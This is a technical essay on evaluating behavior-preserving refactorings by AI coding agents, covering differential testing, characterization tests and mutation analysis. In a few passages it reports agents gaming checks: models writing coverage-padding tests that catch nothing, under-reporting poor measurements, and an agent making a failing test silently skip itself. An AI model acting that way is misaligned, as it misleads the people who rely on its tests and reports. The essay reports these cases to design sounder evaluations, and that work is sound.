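The longest line of work on differential testing for refactoring is on the Java tool SafeRefactor. *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, by Soares, Gheyi and Serey, describes it as a plugin for Eclipse, a programming editor with built-in refactorings. The developer selects a refactoring, and the plugin generates the refactored program. It then finds methods that have the same name and parameter types in both versions, uses Randoop to generate tests for them, and runs every test on both versions. If a test passes on one version and fails on the other, SafeRefactor reports a behavioral change and shows the test. If not, the developer gains only some confidence that the refactoring preserved behavior.

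The following program, slightly shortened from theirs, shows why this is worth doing even for refactorings that an editor performs automatically:

```java
class A {
    int k(long i) { return 10; }
}
class B extends A {
    int k(int i) { return 20; }
    int m() { return new A().k(2); }
}
```

Before the refactoring, the method `m` calls `k(2)` and returns 10, because class `A` has only one method called `k`. Eclipse 3.6 moved `k(int)` from `B` up into `A` without a warning. Java then has two candidates for the call and selects the one that takes an `int`, because 2 is an `int`, so `m` returns 20. Nobody edited `m`, so a reviewer reading the changed lines could easily overlook the change in its behavior. A generated test that calls `m` on both versions finds the difference.

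Soares and colleagues tried SafeRefactor on 24 transformations. Seven were refactorings of real programs between 3,000 and 100,000 lines long. The developers had checked these refactorings with tests and believed they were sound, but SafeRefactor found one behavioral change and two compilation errors among them. The other 17 came from published examples of faulty refactorings, and SafeRefactor detected all but one of their behavioral changes.

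#### The JHotDraw bug

The behavioral change in a real program was in JHotDraw, a Java drawing application of about 23,000 lines. Soares, Murphy-Hill and Gheyi, in *Live Feedback on Behavioral Changes*, tell the story. Two programmers working as a pair wanted to move the code that handles errors out of several classes and into a new one. They gave each of the old classes a field holding an error-handler object, and replaced the old code with a call to it. In simplified form, the result looked like this:

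```java
class Figure implements Serializable {
    ExceptionHandler handler;   // new field
    Object clone() { ... }      // serializes the figure
}
class ExceptionHandler { ... }  // not Serializable
```

Java can convert objects of a class marked `Serializable` into a stream of bytes, for instance to save or copy them. The conversion includes the object's fields, and if one of them holds an object that isn't serializable, Java throws an error. The programmers forgot to mark the new class, so after the refactoring, any attempt to serialize an object with a field holding an instance of that class failed, including the attempt inside `clone`.

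The pair had reviewed each other's work, used refactoring tools and run the test suite, which passed. The researchers running the study also missed the bug, and found it only several months later when they checked the changes with SafeRefactor. In a later prototype that tests only the code a programmer is editing, Randoop generated 26 tests within its one-second limit, and 14 of them exposed the bug. The whole check took about two seconds, and nobody had to think of serialization for it to work. Soares and colleagues point out that FindBugs, which searches code for known patterns of mistakes, would also have warned about the new field. Unlike SafeRefactor, though, FindBugs relies on someone having described the mistake in advance.

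Soares and Gheyi later used the method to test refactoring tools themselves. *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* reports generating 153,444 small Java programs and refactoring them with Eclipse, NetBeans and a research tool. SafeRefactor found 27,597 transformations that changed behavior. Eclipse's developers already had more than 3,000 tests for its refactorings.

#### Testing only the affected methods

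SafeRefactor had problems with large programs because it generated tests for every method the two versions had in common. Some versions of JHotDraw had more than 30,000 such methods, including inherited ones, and fewer than 10% of the generated tests ran code that the refactoring could have affected.

Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues (2014), in *Making refactoring safer through impact analysis*, therefore added a step before test generation and called the new tool SafeRefactorImpact. The step breaks the edit into small changes, such as adding a method or altering a method's body, and applies a rule to each to identify the methods it could affect. For example, adding a method to a class may change the behavior of subclasses that inherit it. The tool then adds every direct or indirect caller of the affected methods to the list and gives Randoop only the listed methods that exist in both versions.

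The comparison covered 45 transformations, 12 of them on larger programs of up to 79,000 lines. On those 12, the analysis cut the number of methods to test by 75% to 99%, and at least 95% of the generated tests ran an affected method. With 20 seconds to generate tests, SafeRefactorImpact detected behavioral changes in five larger cases where SafeRefactor found none. With 120 seconds, SafeRefactor found changes in three of those five. Both tools missed two other changes at 20 seconds, and only SafeRefactorImpact found them at 120.

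One of the five is nearly the same as the JMeter edit. In JHotDraw, a method called `getAttribute` returned `null` when an attribute was missing, but after the refactoring it could return a default value instead. Experts had inspected this change by hand and classified it as preserving behavior, and SafeRefactor missed the difference even when given 120 seconds.

The drawback of this focus is that the analysis can overlook an affected method. SafeRefactorImpact missed one change in a small example that SafeRefactor caught, because it doesn't trace how data moves through a program. The figures also call for some caution because Mongiovi and colleagues ran each tool only once, although Randoop's tests vary from run to run. They determined the right answers largely by comparing the two tools' results and checking them by hand, so a change that both tools missed could have gone uncounted.

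### How much a clean run tells the evaluator

Suppose both versions agree on every input. Let *p* be the probability that a single random input exposes a difference. If the inputs are independent, the probability that *n* of them all show no difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

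(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Dristi and Dwyer used 2,000 inputs per function, which gives a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the two versions differed on more than 0.15% of inputs, a run of 2,000 would reveal a difference at least 95% of the time. The bound is only illustrative for their study, because it assumes inputs are drawn independently, and a fuzzer that builds new inputs from old ones doesn't do that.

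The bound limits how often the versions differ. It does not mean that they are 95% likely to be equivalent. With a bound of 0.15%, a service that handles ten million requests a day could still give 15,000 answers a day that differ from the original code's. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million test inputs with no differences.

The value of *n* should also include only tests that run the affected code, because the others provide no evidence about the refactoring. This number is often smaller than the total number of tests. If only 10% of 2,000 generated tests reach an affected method, the bound on the rate of differences among calls to that method is 3/200, or 1.5%. On this reading, SafeRefactorImpact gained its advantage because most of its tests ran affected code.

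More seriously, the bound holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. Take a function that calculates a fee, written here for illustration:

```python
def fee(amount):
    if amount == 1_000_000:
        return 0
    return amount // 50
```

An agent simplifies the function and drops the special case for 1,000,000. If the generator draws whole numbers evenly from a range of 2³² values, each draw has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting 1,000,000, and a run of 2,000 inputs has about a one in two million chance. The run will almost certainly find no difference, but the 0.15% bound on the rate of differences holds only for evenly drawn numbers. Customers may enter exactly 1,000,000 quite often, which is presumably why somebody wrote the special case.

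Random inputs can also expose changes that recorded traffic misses. A random key is almost never in JMeter's table, so random lookups expose the edit to `get` immediately, while recorded traffic from well-configured test plans might never include a lookup of a missing variable. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024) describes a similar case in JGit, a Java implementation of the version-control system Git. A GPT model condensed two nested checks into one expression in the code that creates a branch. When the user names a starting point that Git can't find among its references, such as branch names, the old version carried on but the new one crashes. Made-up names would trigger the crash on nearly every call that reached the check, but it would never occur for users who start from existing branches.

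SafeRefactor does well on small programs partly because those programs lack rare branches. The tool's web page, *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, lists faulty refactorings by Eclipse 3.4 with the number of tests that exposed each one. In one case 496 of 550 tests exposed the fault, and in another 99 of 102 did. The methods in those examples mostly take no arguments and return the wrong value every time.

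An evaluator can improve on random inputs by having the generator collect the constants that appear in either version of the code and try them, along with the values just above and below. That would find the missing fee rule on the first attempt. This method doesn't help with a condition that depends on a calculation over the whole input, or one that holds only after a long series of calls.

### Renamed code, impossible inputs and hidden state

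Differential testing needs entry points that exist in both versions, but many refactorings rename or move them. SafeRefactor leaves out methods that don't match. The usual solution is to test the changed code through unchanged code that calls it. The codebase may not contain any such callers, especially if it is a library, where the callers are in other people's programs.

SemaDiff, by Ayub and colleagues, fills this gap by having a language model write a new class that calls the changed code and compiles against both versions. In one case, developers had renamed a private method from `defensiveCopy` to `clone`. The generated class avoided both names by calling `getConfigurations`, a public method that relies on the renamed one. The model then wrote tests for the new class, and SemaDiff ran them on both versions.

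Ayub and colleagues tested SemaDiff on 183 hand-labeled commits (saved sets of changes) from seven Java projects. It flagged 53 of the 95 commits that changed behavior and none of the 88 that preserved it. Tests of the generated classes exposed about 98% of the changes it detected, while tests of existing callers exposed only about 15%. Some of the 42 misses may be harmless, since the labels counted any added functionality as a change, even making a private method public.

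They also asked language models to judge the same commits just by reading them. The best model was right 86% of the time, compared with 76% for SemaDiff. But 16% to 19% of the commits that each model flagged as changing behavior had actually preserved it, and the models' verdicts don't come with a test that anyone can rerun.

When a task makes an incompatible change to a public interface, the code that calls it can't compile against both versions. The evaluator then needs an adapter, a small piece of code outside the repository that translates each old call into its new form, such as `get` into `lookup`. The agent shouldn't write the adapter, because one that also turned an empty string back into `null` would hide the JMeter change.

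A second complaint is that generated inputs can be impossible in practice. Mongiovi and colleagues give an example in which a button on a screen passes its clicks to another object, the mediator. In one version the program has to attach the mediator before anyone clicks, and in the other the mediator is there from the start. A generated test clicked a new button without attaching a mediator. One version crashed and the other worked, so the tool reported a behavioral change. If the real program always attaches the mediator, it would be wrong to reject the refactoring on this evidence. McKeeman heard the same complaint, "Nobody would do that," from DIGITAL's developers.

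Generating better inputs helps. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of quality for C programs used as test inputs, from random characters up to programs that resemble real ones. When a generated program exposed a difference, his system ran it again with checks on every arithmetic operation and discarded it if it broke the rules of C. An evaluator can likewise discard inputs that break the original code's requirements, wherever those are written down or someone can infer them, as Dristi and Dwyer's study did for its exercises.

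Which calls to test depends on who might call the code. Soares and colleagues favor an "open world" assumption, under which any public method may have callers that nobody in the project knows about, so a test may use any sequence of public calls. The developers of the research tool that Soares and Gheyi tested took the opposite view and rejected four bug reports because they thought only the code in front of them counted. The open world assumption suits a published library, but for the internal classes of a finished application it will lead to correct refactorings being rejected.

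Hidden state can conceal a real change from a test that is too simple. One refactoring in the study by Mongiovi and colleagues concerned a queue that holds at most three items. In the new version, all queues accidentally shared storage. A test with a single queue would pass on both versions. The generated test that exposed the fault put one item in a first queue and three in a second, and the new version rejected the last item because the shared storage already held three.

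An object can also share state with a value it has already returned. Ayub and colleagues give the example of `getTokenList`, a method in an Apache project that built a new list before a refactoring and returned a view of the object's internal array afterward. The two lists have the same contents, so comparing them does not reveal the change. But adding an item to the returned list now raises an error, and overwriting an item now alters the original object. To catch this, a tool can generate sequences of calls that create several objects and keep using the results, as Randoop does, though this multiplies the number of possible inputs.

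Settings are a form of state that testers tend to forget. McKeeman counts command-line options, configuration files and environment variables as inputs and recommends generating them too. In the first test with generated options, one compiler could not compile its own header files.

If the evaluator doesn't control all the state that affects a program, the two versions can produce different results for reasons unrelated to the refactoring. To detect this, the evaluator can run the original version twice on each input and compare the results. If they differ, they depend on something uncontrolled, such as the time or the order in which threads (parts of a program that run at once) take turns. The evaluator can then fix the cause or drop the input. Dropping it avoids wrongly rejecting the refactoring but leaves that behavior unchecked, and in programs with many threads this can be a large part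 of what they do. SafeRefactorImpact doesn't handle such programs reliably. It also doesn't compare printed output, and it could not generate tests for some changes to JHotDraw's graphical interface.

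## Recording the old behavior before the edit: characterization tests

Differential testing needs a working copy of the original code every time it checks a refactoring. Running the original before anyone edits it and saving the results takes less work. A test that uses these saved results as its expected results is a characterization test, a term Michael Feathers coined.

In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers argues that nobody knows what a lot of software is supposed to do, although most testing assumes that someone does. Feathers recommends that a programmer who has to change such code first write tests that record what it does now, right or wrong. One example is a function that strips HTML-like tags from text. Given `<>`, it returns an empty string, and nobody can tell from the code alone whether that is a bug. Feathers would leave the test for that result in place until someone finds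 out. Feathers writes that once a system is in production, it "becomes its own specification", and recalls fixing a bug as a new programmer, only for users to complain that they had depended on it.

### The steps, applied to JMeter

The programmer calls the code from a test, gives an expected value that is sure to be wrong, and runs the test to see what the code returns. For a missing key in JMeter, the first attempt might look like this:

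```java
@Test
public void x() {
    JMeterVariables vars = new JMeterVariables();
    assertEquals("dummy", vars.get("missing"));
}
```

The test fails with a message that it expected `dummy` but got `null`. The programmer copies the real result into the test and gives it a proper name:

```java
@Test
public void missingKeyReturnsNull() {
    JMeterVariables vars = new JMeterVariables();
    assertNull(vars.get("missing"));
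}
```

After the agent's edit, `get` returns an empty string and this test fails. Feathers's example uses `null` as the dummy value, which works there because the function returns text. Here `null` would have matched the real result, so the dummy has to be a value the code could not plausibly return.

A programmer who edits a test until it passes may end up with an assertion that can't fail. ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) therefore recommends a variation in which the programmer writes the test with the right value, watches it pass, then briefly sabotages the code to check that the test fails on the expected line. In the post's example, a method updates a restaurant reservation and emails the customer. The test had three assertions, so checking them took three separate sabotages, including commenting out the line that saves the reservation.

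The programmer repeats these steps until the tests cover the code about to change, and then freezes the tests. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) turns this into rules for an automated workflow. Line and branch coverage must each reach a set threshold, and the tests must cover the critical paths. From then on, any new version of the code must pass the tests and produce no new warnings. A person examines any code that can't be tested this way, because it is often dead code, a handler for an impossible error, or code whose result depends on the timing of threads.

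Coverage is a poor guide to when to stop recording, though. One lookup of a stored key covers all of JMeter's original `get`, so the programmer could meet a coverage threshold without recording the `null` returned for a missing key. The branch that matters, `if (val == null)`, exists only in the refactored version, which hasn't been written yet. Whoever makes the recordings has to think of trying a missing key, based on what a lookup is for. A standing list of awkward inputs, such as missing keys, empty strings and repeated calls, would probably help more than a higher threshold.

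### Saving the whole output

When a result is too large or intricate to describe in assertions, the programmer can save the program's entire output as a file, called a golden master, and compare later output with it. The Code Whisperer's *Surviving legacy code with golden master and sampling* recommends this for old code that is hard to test in small pieces. Text output is easiest to compare, and if a program produces none, the programmer can carefully add logging statements before refactoring.

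One saved output covers only one path through the program, so the method needs many of them. If a random number generator can produce the inputs, the programmer seeds it with *m* + *p* × *i* for each run, where *m* and *p* are arbitrary fixed numbers and *i* counts the runs from 0. With *m* = 100 and *p* = 7, the seeds are 100, 107, 114 and so on. Reusing the seeds after the refactoring produces the same inputs. According to The Code Whisperer, the resulting tests catch really obvious mistakes but can miss subtler ones.

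A golden master for JMeter could hold the text of every request that a sample test plan sends. If the plan refers to an undefined variable, the original version leaves `${UNDEF}` in the text, and the refactored version may remove it. The new output would then differ from the golden master, even though nobody had thought about `get` or `null`. The comparison would miss this change if the plan defined all its variables.

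When the files differ, a person normally decides whether the code is wrong or the golden master is out of date. An automatic scorer can't judge this, so every detail in the file becomes a requirement. The Code Whisperer suggests filtering out noise, including friendly wording that someone may later revise. In a refactoring, the wording of a message is part of the observable behavior, so an evaluator should filter only what varies between runs of the original code, such as timestamps.

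### What the evaluator gains and loses by fixing the inputs

Characterization tests and differential testing both use the original version as the oracle. Characterization tests record its behavior on inputs chosen before the edit, whereas a differential tester can choose inputs after seeing the edit, including some that exercise a branch the agent added.

Once the old behavior is recorded, the original code doesn't have to run again. This saves a lot of time and effort if the code needs an obsolete database server or takes an hour to start. Even for ordinary code, it roughly halves the number of runs when there are hundreds of rollouts of the same task. People can read the recordings before they are used and remove any that captured noise. The project can keep them as regular tests, and every agent faces the same checks.

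Agents graded with a fixed test suite all benefit from the same gaps in it. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) grades migrations of whole repositories with such a suite, and later searches found a counterexample in 60 of the 88 submissions that had passed every test.

### A commercial codebase, recorded and then refactored

*AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (Smolić, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) applies this sequence to the front end of a commercial web application. The application began as a prototype and had grown to about 19,000 lines, mostly TypeScript, with only a few end-to-end tests. The company wanted AI models to work on the code, but thought it was too disorganized for them and that paying people to refactor it would cost too much.

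In the first phase, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole front end and planned which parts to test. Models in the code editor Cursor then wrote the tests, under rules that forbade changing the source code. Each test had to pass on the existing code. If the models couldn't repair a failing test within a limited number of attempts, the workflow deleted it. A developer reviewed the result of each round, but not the individual tests as the models wrote them.

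This produced 382 tests in 87 files, more than 16,000 lines including the supporting code. It took hours instead of the weeks the researchers would have expected. In the modules they targeted, which held most of the application's logic, the tests covered 78% of branches and 68% of lines. These figures exclude areas such as visual themes and interface translations.

The main failure in this phase was that nearly 40% of the tests the models wrote without further guidance raised coverage but were ineffective. Smolić and colleagues had set coverage as the goal, and the models took a shortcut to reach it. The researchers planted small faults in the code to find the tests that didn't detect them, then removed or changed those tests. The rule of deleting tests that kept failing may also have left some hard-to-capture behavior untested, because tests for that behavior were more likely to keep failing,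 and the finished suite would not show the gap.

In the second phase, the models refactored the application and could edit the tests only in rare cases, such as after renaming a variable. They added 146 files and deleted 120. The share of code in the layer that maps web addresses to pages fell from 96% to 29%, and imports of other project code into that layer fell from 893 to 379. The front end grew by 16%, to about 21,600 lines, while the average number of independent paths through a function fell slightly, from 2.24 to 2.13.

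In this phase, the code improved only on goals that the researchers had stated explicitly, and the models tended not to report poor measurements unless pressed. Smolić and colleagues therefore recommend measuring quality with programs that don't rely on a language model.

The study concludes that the refactoring preserved externally observable behavior, but its evidence is the test suite that guided the work. It describes no separate check with other inputs, and about a third of the lines in the targeted modules never ran under test. It also doesn't report how many regressions the tests caught or how many test edits were made under the exception for renames. With so many files deleted or moved, updating the tests' import paths alone may have taken many edits. The study is good evidence that models can quickly build a large recorded suite and reorganize an application under it, but much weaker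 evidence that the application still behaves the same.

### Recording calls while the existing tests run

An evaluator can log what each function receives and returns while the project's own tests run, without writing new tests. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to translation from Go to Rust. Like refactoring, translation should preserve behavior, though it changes the language as well as the structure.

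Oxidizer, a tool that translates Go projects to Rust, adds logging statements to every Go function and runs the project's tests to record inputs and outputs. It then builds one Rust test per function, which replays all the recorded inputs and passes only if every output matches. While checking a function, it sends the calls that function makes to the original Go code, so a mistake in another translated function can't affect the result. On seven open-source projects, the largest with about 6,600 lines and 369 functions, an average of 73% of the functions translated by Claude 3 Sonnet matched all their recordings.

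This method records many more results than the tests check, because it logs every function's output, even when no assertion checks it. But it can only record calls that the tests make. In the histogram project, where tests ran 43% of the statements, about a third of the functions had no recordings. In the other six projects, tests ran at least 92.9% of the statements.

Oxidizer counts a function without recordings as a failure, whereas an ordinary test suite lets untested code pass by default. Under Oxidizer's rule, Histogram could score no higher than about 67%. It scored 63%, so nearly every function that had a recording matched. The largest project, a library for bank transfers, scored a similar 65% although its tests ran almost all of the code, so most of its failures must have had causes other than missing recordings. An evaluator who copied Oxidizer's rule would avoid wrongly accepting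 untested code but would reject every refactoring of it, however careful.

Oxidizer also relies on each old function having exactly one counterpart in the new code. A refactoring that splits or merges functions breaks this correspondence, so the evaluator would have to keep only the recordings of functions that survive.

### Recordings that fail on sound refactorings

Oxidizer correctly translated a function that shuffles a list of numbers, but Zhang and colleagues could not validate the translation because its output never matched the recorded order. Within one language, fixing the random seed often helps, but a correct refactoring that draws two random numbers in a different order will still produce different output. In such cases, recording a property is safer, for example that the result contains each number exactly once.

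Recordings can also become outdated even if the code doesn't change, because the evaluator may replay them months later on another machine. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite code for readability and ran the existing tests on each version. Even the original code failed some of them, apparently because the experiment's setup broke tests with hard-coded line breaks. An evaluator can catch this by replaying all the recordings on the original code in the grading environment and dropping any that fail. This takes one more run of the original code, and the evaluator can reuse the results for every rollout.

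In the same experiment, tests often could not run on the rewritten code because the models had renamed or restructured the methods that the tests called. Tests that record a private helper's behavior by calling it directly are open to the same problem, since the refactoring may be intended to remove that helper. As in differential testing, the solution is to call public methods instead, which can reveal a good deal about a private one. In the `defensiveCopy` example from Ayub and colleagues, the generated class stores an array in an object, replaces the array's first element, and then retrieves the object's contents. If the private method has copied the array as intended, the object still returns the old element.

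However, public methods are harder to set up, and each call may reach only a few of the branches inside. Feathers considers the hardest part of the process to be separating a piece of code from its dependencies so that a test can run it. Programmers would often have to refactor to do this, before they have the tests that are supposed to make refactoring safe. One compromise is to record helpers as well, but use those recordings only to locate a fault after a public method's test has failed.

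### Bugs recorded as correct

A characterization test records the code's current behavior, including its bugs. The evaluator wants this during a refactoring, but if the project keeps the tests afterward, any test that recorded a bug will fail when someone fixes that bug.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this might happen. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. They then gave a language model the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and had the model write tests for the change. As in existing test generators, the model revised each test until the test passed on the code the model had been given.

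Between 8% and 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behavior, so they passed with the fault and failed without it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and a normal generator would have discarded those because they failed. After several later commits, 83% to 91% of the tests that asserted faulty behavior still did.

The same numbers also indicate how often generated characterization tests catch a change in behavior. If the faulty code were the original version and the correct code were the refactored one, a test that passes only when the fault is present would be a good characterization test, because it would fail when the behavior changed. Only 8% to 17% of the tests would have done this. The comparison is harsh, because the project's own tests had already missed every fault, and some faults were near the changed lines instead of on them. Still, a model that writes one test to cover some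 code will usually miss a small change in what the code does.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, recommends checking expected outputs against specifications or with developers. For recorded outputs, that check can wait until after the refactoring, when the maintainers decide which recordings to keep. An evaluator who only needs a score can skip the check and delete all the recordings.

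### Who should make the recordings, and when

Recordings must come from the original code. This is easy to get wrong with automatic test generators, because many of them treat the code as correct when a generated test fails. The repair instructions in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) tell the model to replace the expected value with the one the code returned, which the prompt labels `correct_value`. If a failing test asserted that something was true, the instructions tell the model to assert that it is false. *YATE* (2025) records observed values in a similar way, and if the code throws an error, it can rewrite the test to expect that error.

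These rules produce characterization tests only when applied before the edit. Tests written by the same rules afterward record the new behavior as correct, which has the same effect as an agent rewriting a failing test to match its own code.

Generating a second suite from the refactored code and comparing it with the first doesn't reliably show whether behavior changed. According to *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), models write substantially different tests when code looks different but behaves the same, and they often miss small edits that change behavior. Both problems apply when a refactoring hides a behavior change.

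An agent being scored should therefore not make the recordings that decide its score. It would have an incentive to make weak ones, and it might make them too late or not at all. Dipongkor and colleagues found that half of the agent-written pull requests that changed testable code contained no test changes. Where agents changed both code and tests, the new tests increased coverage of the agent's own changes in only 36% of Java cases and 22.5% of Python cases.

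*RefAgent* (Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh, 2025) assigns refactoring and testing to separate agents, which suits evaluation. Before any refactoring starts, the tester agent uses the Java test generator EvoSuite to produce tests from the original program. If the refactored class fails, the tester agent sends back a summary and the failing tests, for up to 20 rounds. If the class still fails, the system discards the refactoring.

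For scoring, the evaluator should make the recordings before the rollout and run them from a copy that the agent can't edit, because agents sometimes disable tests. *FreshBrew* (2025) reports an agent that made a failing test silently skip itself. The evaluator should also hide at least some of the recordings, as Raghavendra and colleagues do with the added tests in SWE Atlas, because an agent that can read every input and expected result can write code that works only for those cases.

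A good agent should probably still write characterization tests as a working aid. If the task asks for such tests, the evaluator can run each one on the original version. For example, a test that expects an empty string for a missing key will fail there if only the new version returns one, which shows that the test records the new behavior. This check works only if the names the test calls exist in both versions, and a test that passes on the original may still miss a change in behavior.

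## Testing the tests with deliberate faults: mutation analysis

Passing tests mean little unless they would have failed on a broken refactoring. One way to check is mutation analysis, which involves deliberately breaking the code and running the tests. Its defenders want evaluators to do this before trusting any test suite, whether maintainers wrote the tests or a program recorded them.

In mutation analysis, a tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, and puts one small fault in each. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Many tools create mutants by fixed rules. The rules in PIT, a tool for Java, include replacing `+` with `-`, changing `>=` to `>`, deleting calls to void methods and making methods return empty values.

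*Investigating Mutation-Guided Refactoring Using Large Language Models* (Djajadi, 2026) gives a minimal example. A test checks that `add(0, 0)` returns 0. If a mutant subtracts instead of adding, the result is still 0, so the mutant survives. A test that expects `add(3, 2)` to return 5 kills it, because the mutant returns 1. Both tests have the same coverage. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write tests. It bases 80% of its quality score on mutants and none on coverage, which weak assertions can inflate.

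Mutation analysis checks tests against small deliberate faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, even though nobody expects a coding agent to make that mistake. It relies on an assumption called the coupling effect, that tests which catch small faults also catch larger ones. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts mutation analysis to AI agents' workflows, gives a guarantee about catching real regressions that depends on this assumption. The assumption is plausible because a test can detect a swapped sign only if it runs the line on an input where the sign affects the result and then checks that result, and such a test will probably catch a bigger fault on the same line too. But the coupling effect is a generalization about typical faults and can fail for any particular one.

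Mutation analysis measures the tests, not the refactoring, so an evaluator can finish it before the agent starts. The same procedure can measure how well a set of inputs for differential testing detects faults. The evaluator runs the inputs on the original version and on each mutant, instead of on the refactored version, and counts how many mutants behave differently from the original.

### Using it on a refactoring task

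Mutating a whole repository can produce many mutants. Djajadi's run of PIT on the charting library JFreeChart produced 36,676, most of them irrelevant to any one refactoring. The evaluator should therefore mutate only the code that the agent will refactor. Charoosaei and colleagues cite research in which mutants chosen for their relevance to a code change correlated more strongly with real bugs than mutants sampled evenly from the program. If the task comes from a past refactoring by a human developer, the evaluator already knows which code to mutate. For an open-ended task, the evaluator may have to wait for the agent to finish and then mutate the original version of the code it changed.

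Suppose an agent has to split up a long billing function, and a tool makes 40 mutants of it. For 12 of them, no test runs the faulty line. For another 10, a test runs the line but every test still passes. The tests kill the remaining 18, so the mutation score is 18/40, or 45%.

Some tools and studies leave out mutants that no test runs. Djajadi does this, and would report 18/28, or 64%. On JFreeChart, leaving them out raises the score from 34% to 60%. An evaluator of refactorings should count these mutants, because the agent can also break code that no test runs.

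Catching the 12 mutants that never ran requires tests that reach new code, while catching the 10 undetected ones requires better inputs or assertions. An agent can write both. In *Testuary* (2026), an agent receives a list of surviving mutants and edits the tests but can't change the source code. The system keeps the best passing version of the suite, so a later edit can't lower the score.

If writing better tests would be too much work, the evaluator can drop the task. But dropping many tasks this way leaves a benchmark of mostly well-tested code, which is probably also the easiest code to refactor safely. The evaluator can also keep the task and trust its reward less, but the mutation score doesn't determine how much less.

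The probability of missing an agent's error could be well above or below the 55% of mutants that survived. The tool puts faults wherever its rules apply, which may not be where the refactoring is difficult and an agent makes mistakes. Mutants also come in clusters, so their results are not independent. If all 12 that never ran are in one branch, a single good test could kill them all and raise the score to 75%. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists this lack of independence among its unsolved limitations. A real error may also change several results at once, which gives the tests more chances to catch it.

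Tests that kill every mutant can still miss faults. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for tests that kill all of *M* mutants drawn independently from the same source. At the 95% confidence level, the share of further mutants from that source that would survive is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*M*), or about 7% for 40 mutants. The bound does not apply to other kinds of faults.

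### The JMeter edit as a surviving mutant

JMeter's original `get` is a single return statement, so the only default PIT rules that apply to it are those that replace a return value. They produce a mutant that returns an empty string or `null` for every key. The example test from the start, which stores `example.org` and looks it up, fails on either mutant, so its mutation score on `get` is 100%. But the test still passes after the edit that changed JMeter's behavior.

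The edit itself can serve as a mutant. It returns an empty string only when the key is missing, so the test passes and the mutant survives. Its survival shows that the tests need a lookup of a missing key. PIT's default rules could not have created this mutant because the original code has no branch to alter, but a person or a language model could have written it by looking for plausible mistakes in rewriting the method.

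Mutating the refactored version would also have exposed the gap. One of PIT's rules removes an equality check so that the program always takes the "else" path. Applying this rule to `if (val == null)` produces a method that always returns `val`, as the original version does. The illustrative test passes on this mutant as well, so it can't distinguish the refactored version from the original. But the evaluator has to repeat this analysis for every rollout, and it only helps when the agent's mistake leaves something in the code to mutate.

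### How strong are the tests that agents write?

If agents are to fill the gaps, their tests have to be good at finding faults. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) had six agents write complete test suites for 165 open-source command-line programs from a detailed specification, without the source code. The programs had 74 mutants on average, each breaking one requirement. The mutants were designed to be hard to catch by accident, and 73% of them made exactly one test in the reference suite fail.

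Claude Opus 5 wrote the best suites, which killed 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's killed 50.1%, and the other four agents' each killed less than 40%. Most of the tests were correct, and 96% of those by Opus passed on the real program, but the suites missed faults because they left cases untested. For example, one mutant of the code-search tool ast-grep ignored the second of two files. GPT-5.6 Sol only tested a search with one file and missed the fault, while Opus tried two files and caught it.

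Someone checking a refactoring can run the original program, which these agents could not do. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol the working program along with the specification. The share of correct tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could get the expected outputs by running the program, but it still had to find inputs that would expose the faults.

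*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports much higher scores. On 100 Python classes, suites from ten model configurations killed between 90.2% and 96.2% of mutants, compared with 88.3% for human-written suites on the 82 classes where those ran. Cosmic Ray, a rule-based tool, generated the mutants, and the code under test was single classes, not whole applications. The gap between the two studies therefore doesn't show that one set of models writes better tests. A rule such as "accept any suite that scores 80%" is meaningful only if the mutants are specified.

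### Finding out whether edited tests became weaker

Refactorings often require changes to the tests, and an agent may weaken a test while adapting it. *Mutation Testing as a Safety Net for Test Code Refactoring* (Parsai, Murgia and colleagues, 2015) proposes running the old and new tests on the same mutants and comparing the results. If the edit only reorganized the tests, they should kill the same mutants as before.

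The researchers demonstrated this on a small payroll program written for the purpose. One test checked the pay of three types of employee and required a manager to earn at least 2,500. The researchers split it into three tests and planted a copy-and-paste mistake, so that the new manager test required only 1,500. All the tests still passed, and coverage stayed at 100%. The mutation tool made two mutants by swapping plus and minus signs. The old test killed the mutant that subtracted a manager's extra pay instead of adding it, but the new tests killed neither.

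Parsai and colleagues also studied a real refactoring of test classes in Codec, an open-source Java project. The developers had changed the production code too, so the researchers applied only the test changes to the earlier version. The old and new tests killed the same number of mutants. The evidence is only one planted mistake and one project where nothing appeared to be wrong, but the payroll example shows a loss that neither test results nor coverage could reveal.

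The comparison can miss a weakened test if another test kills the same mutant. Recording which tests kill each mutant, instead of only the total, would reduce this problem. The comparison also requires both sets of tests to run on the same code. If the agent renamed functions that the tests call, an evaluator would need an adapter, as in differential testing. Without one, the old tests run on mutants of the original version and the new tests on mutants of the refactored version, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

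### Refactoring guided by surviving mutants

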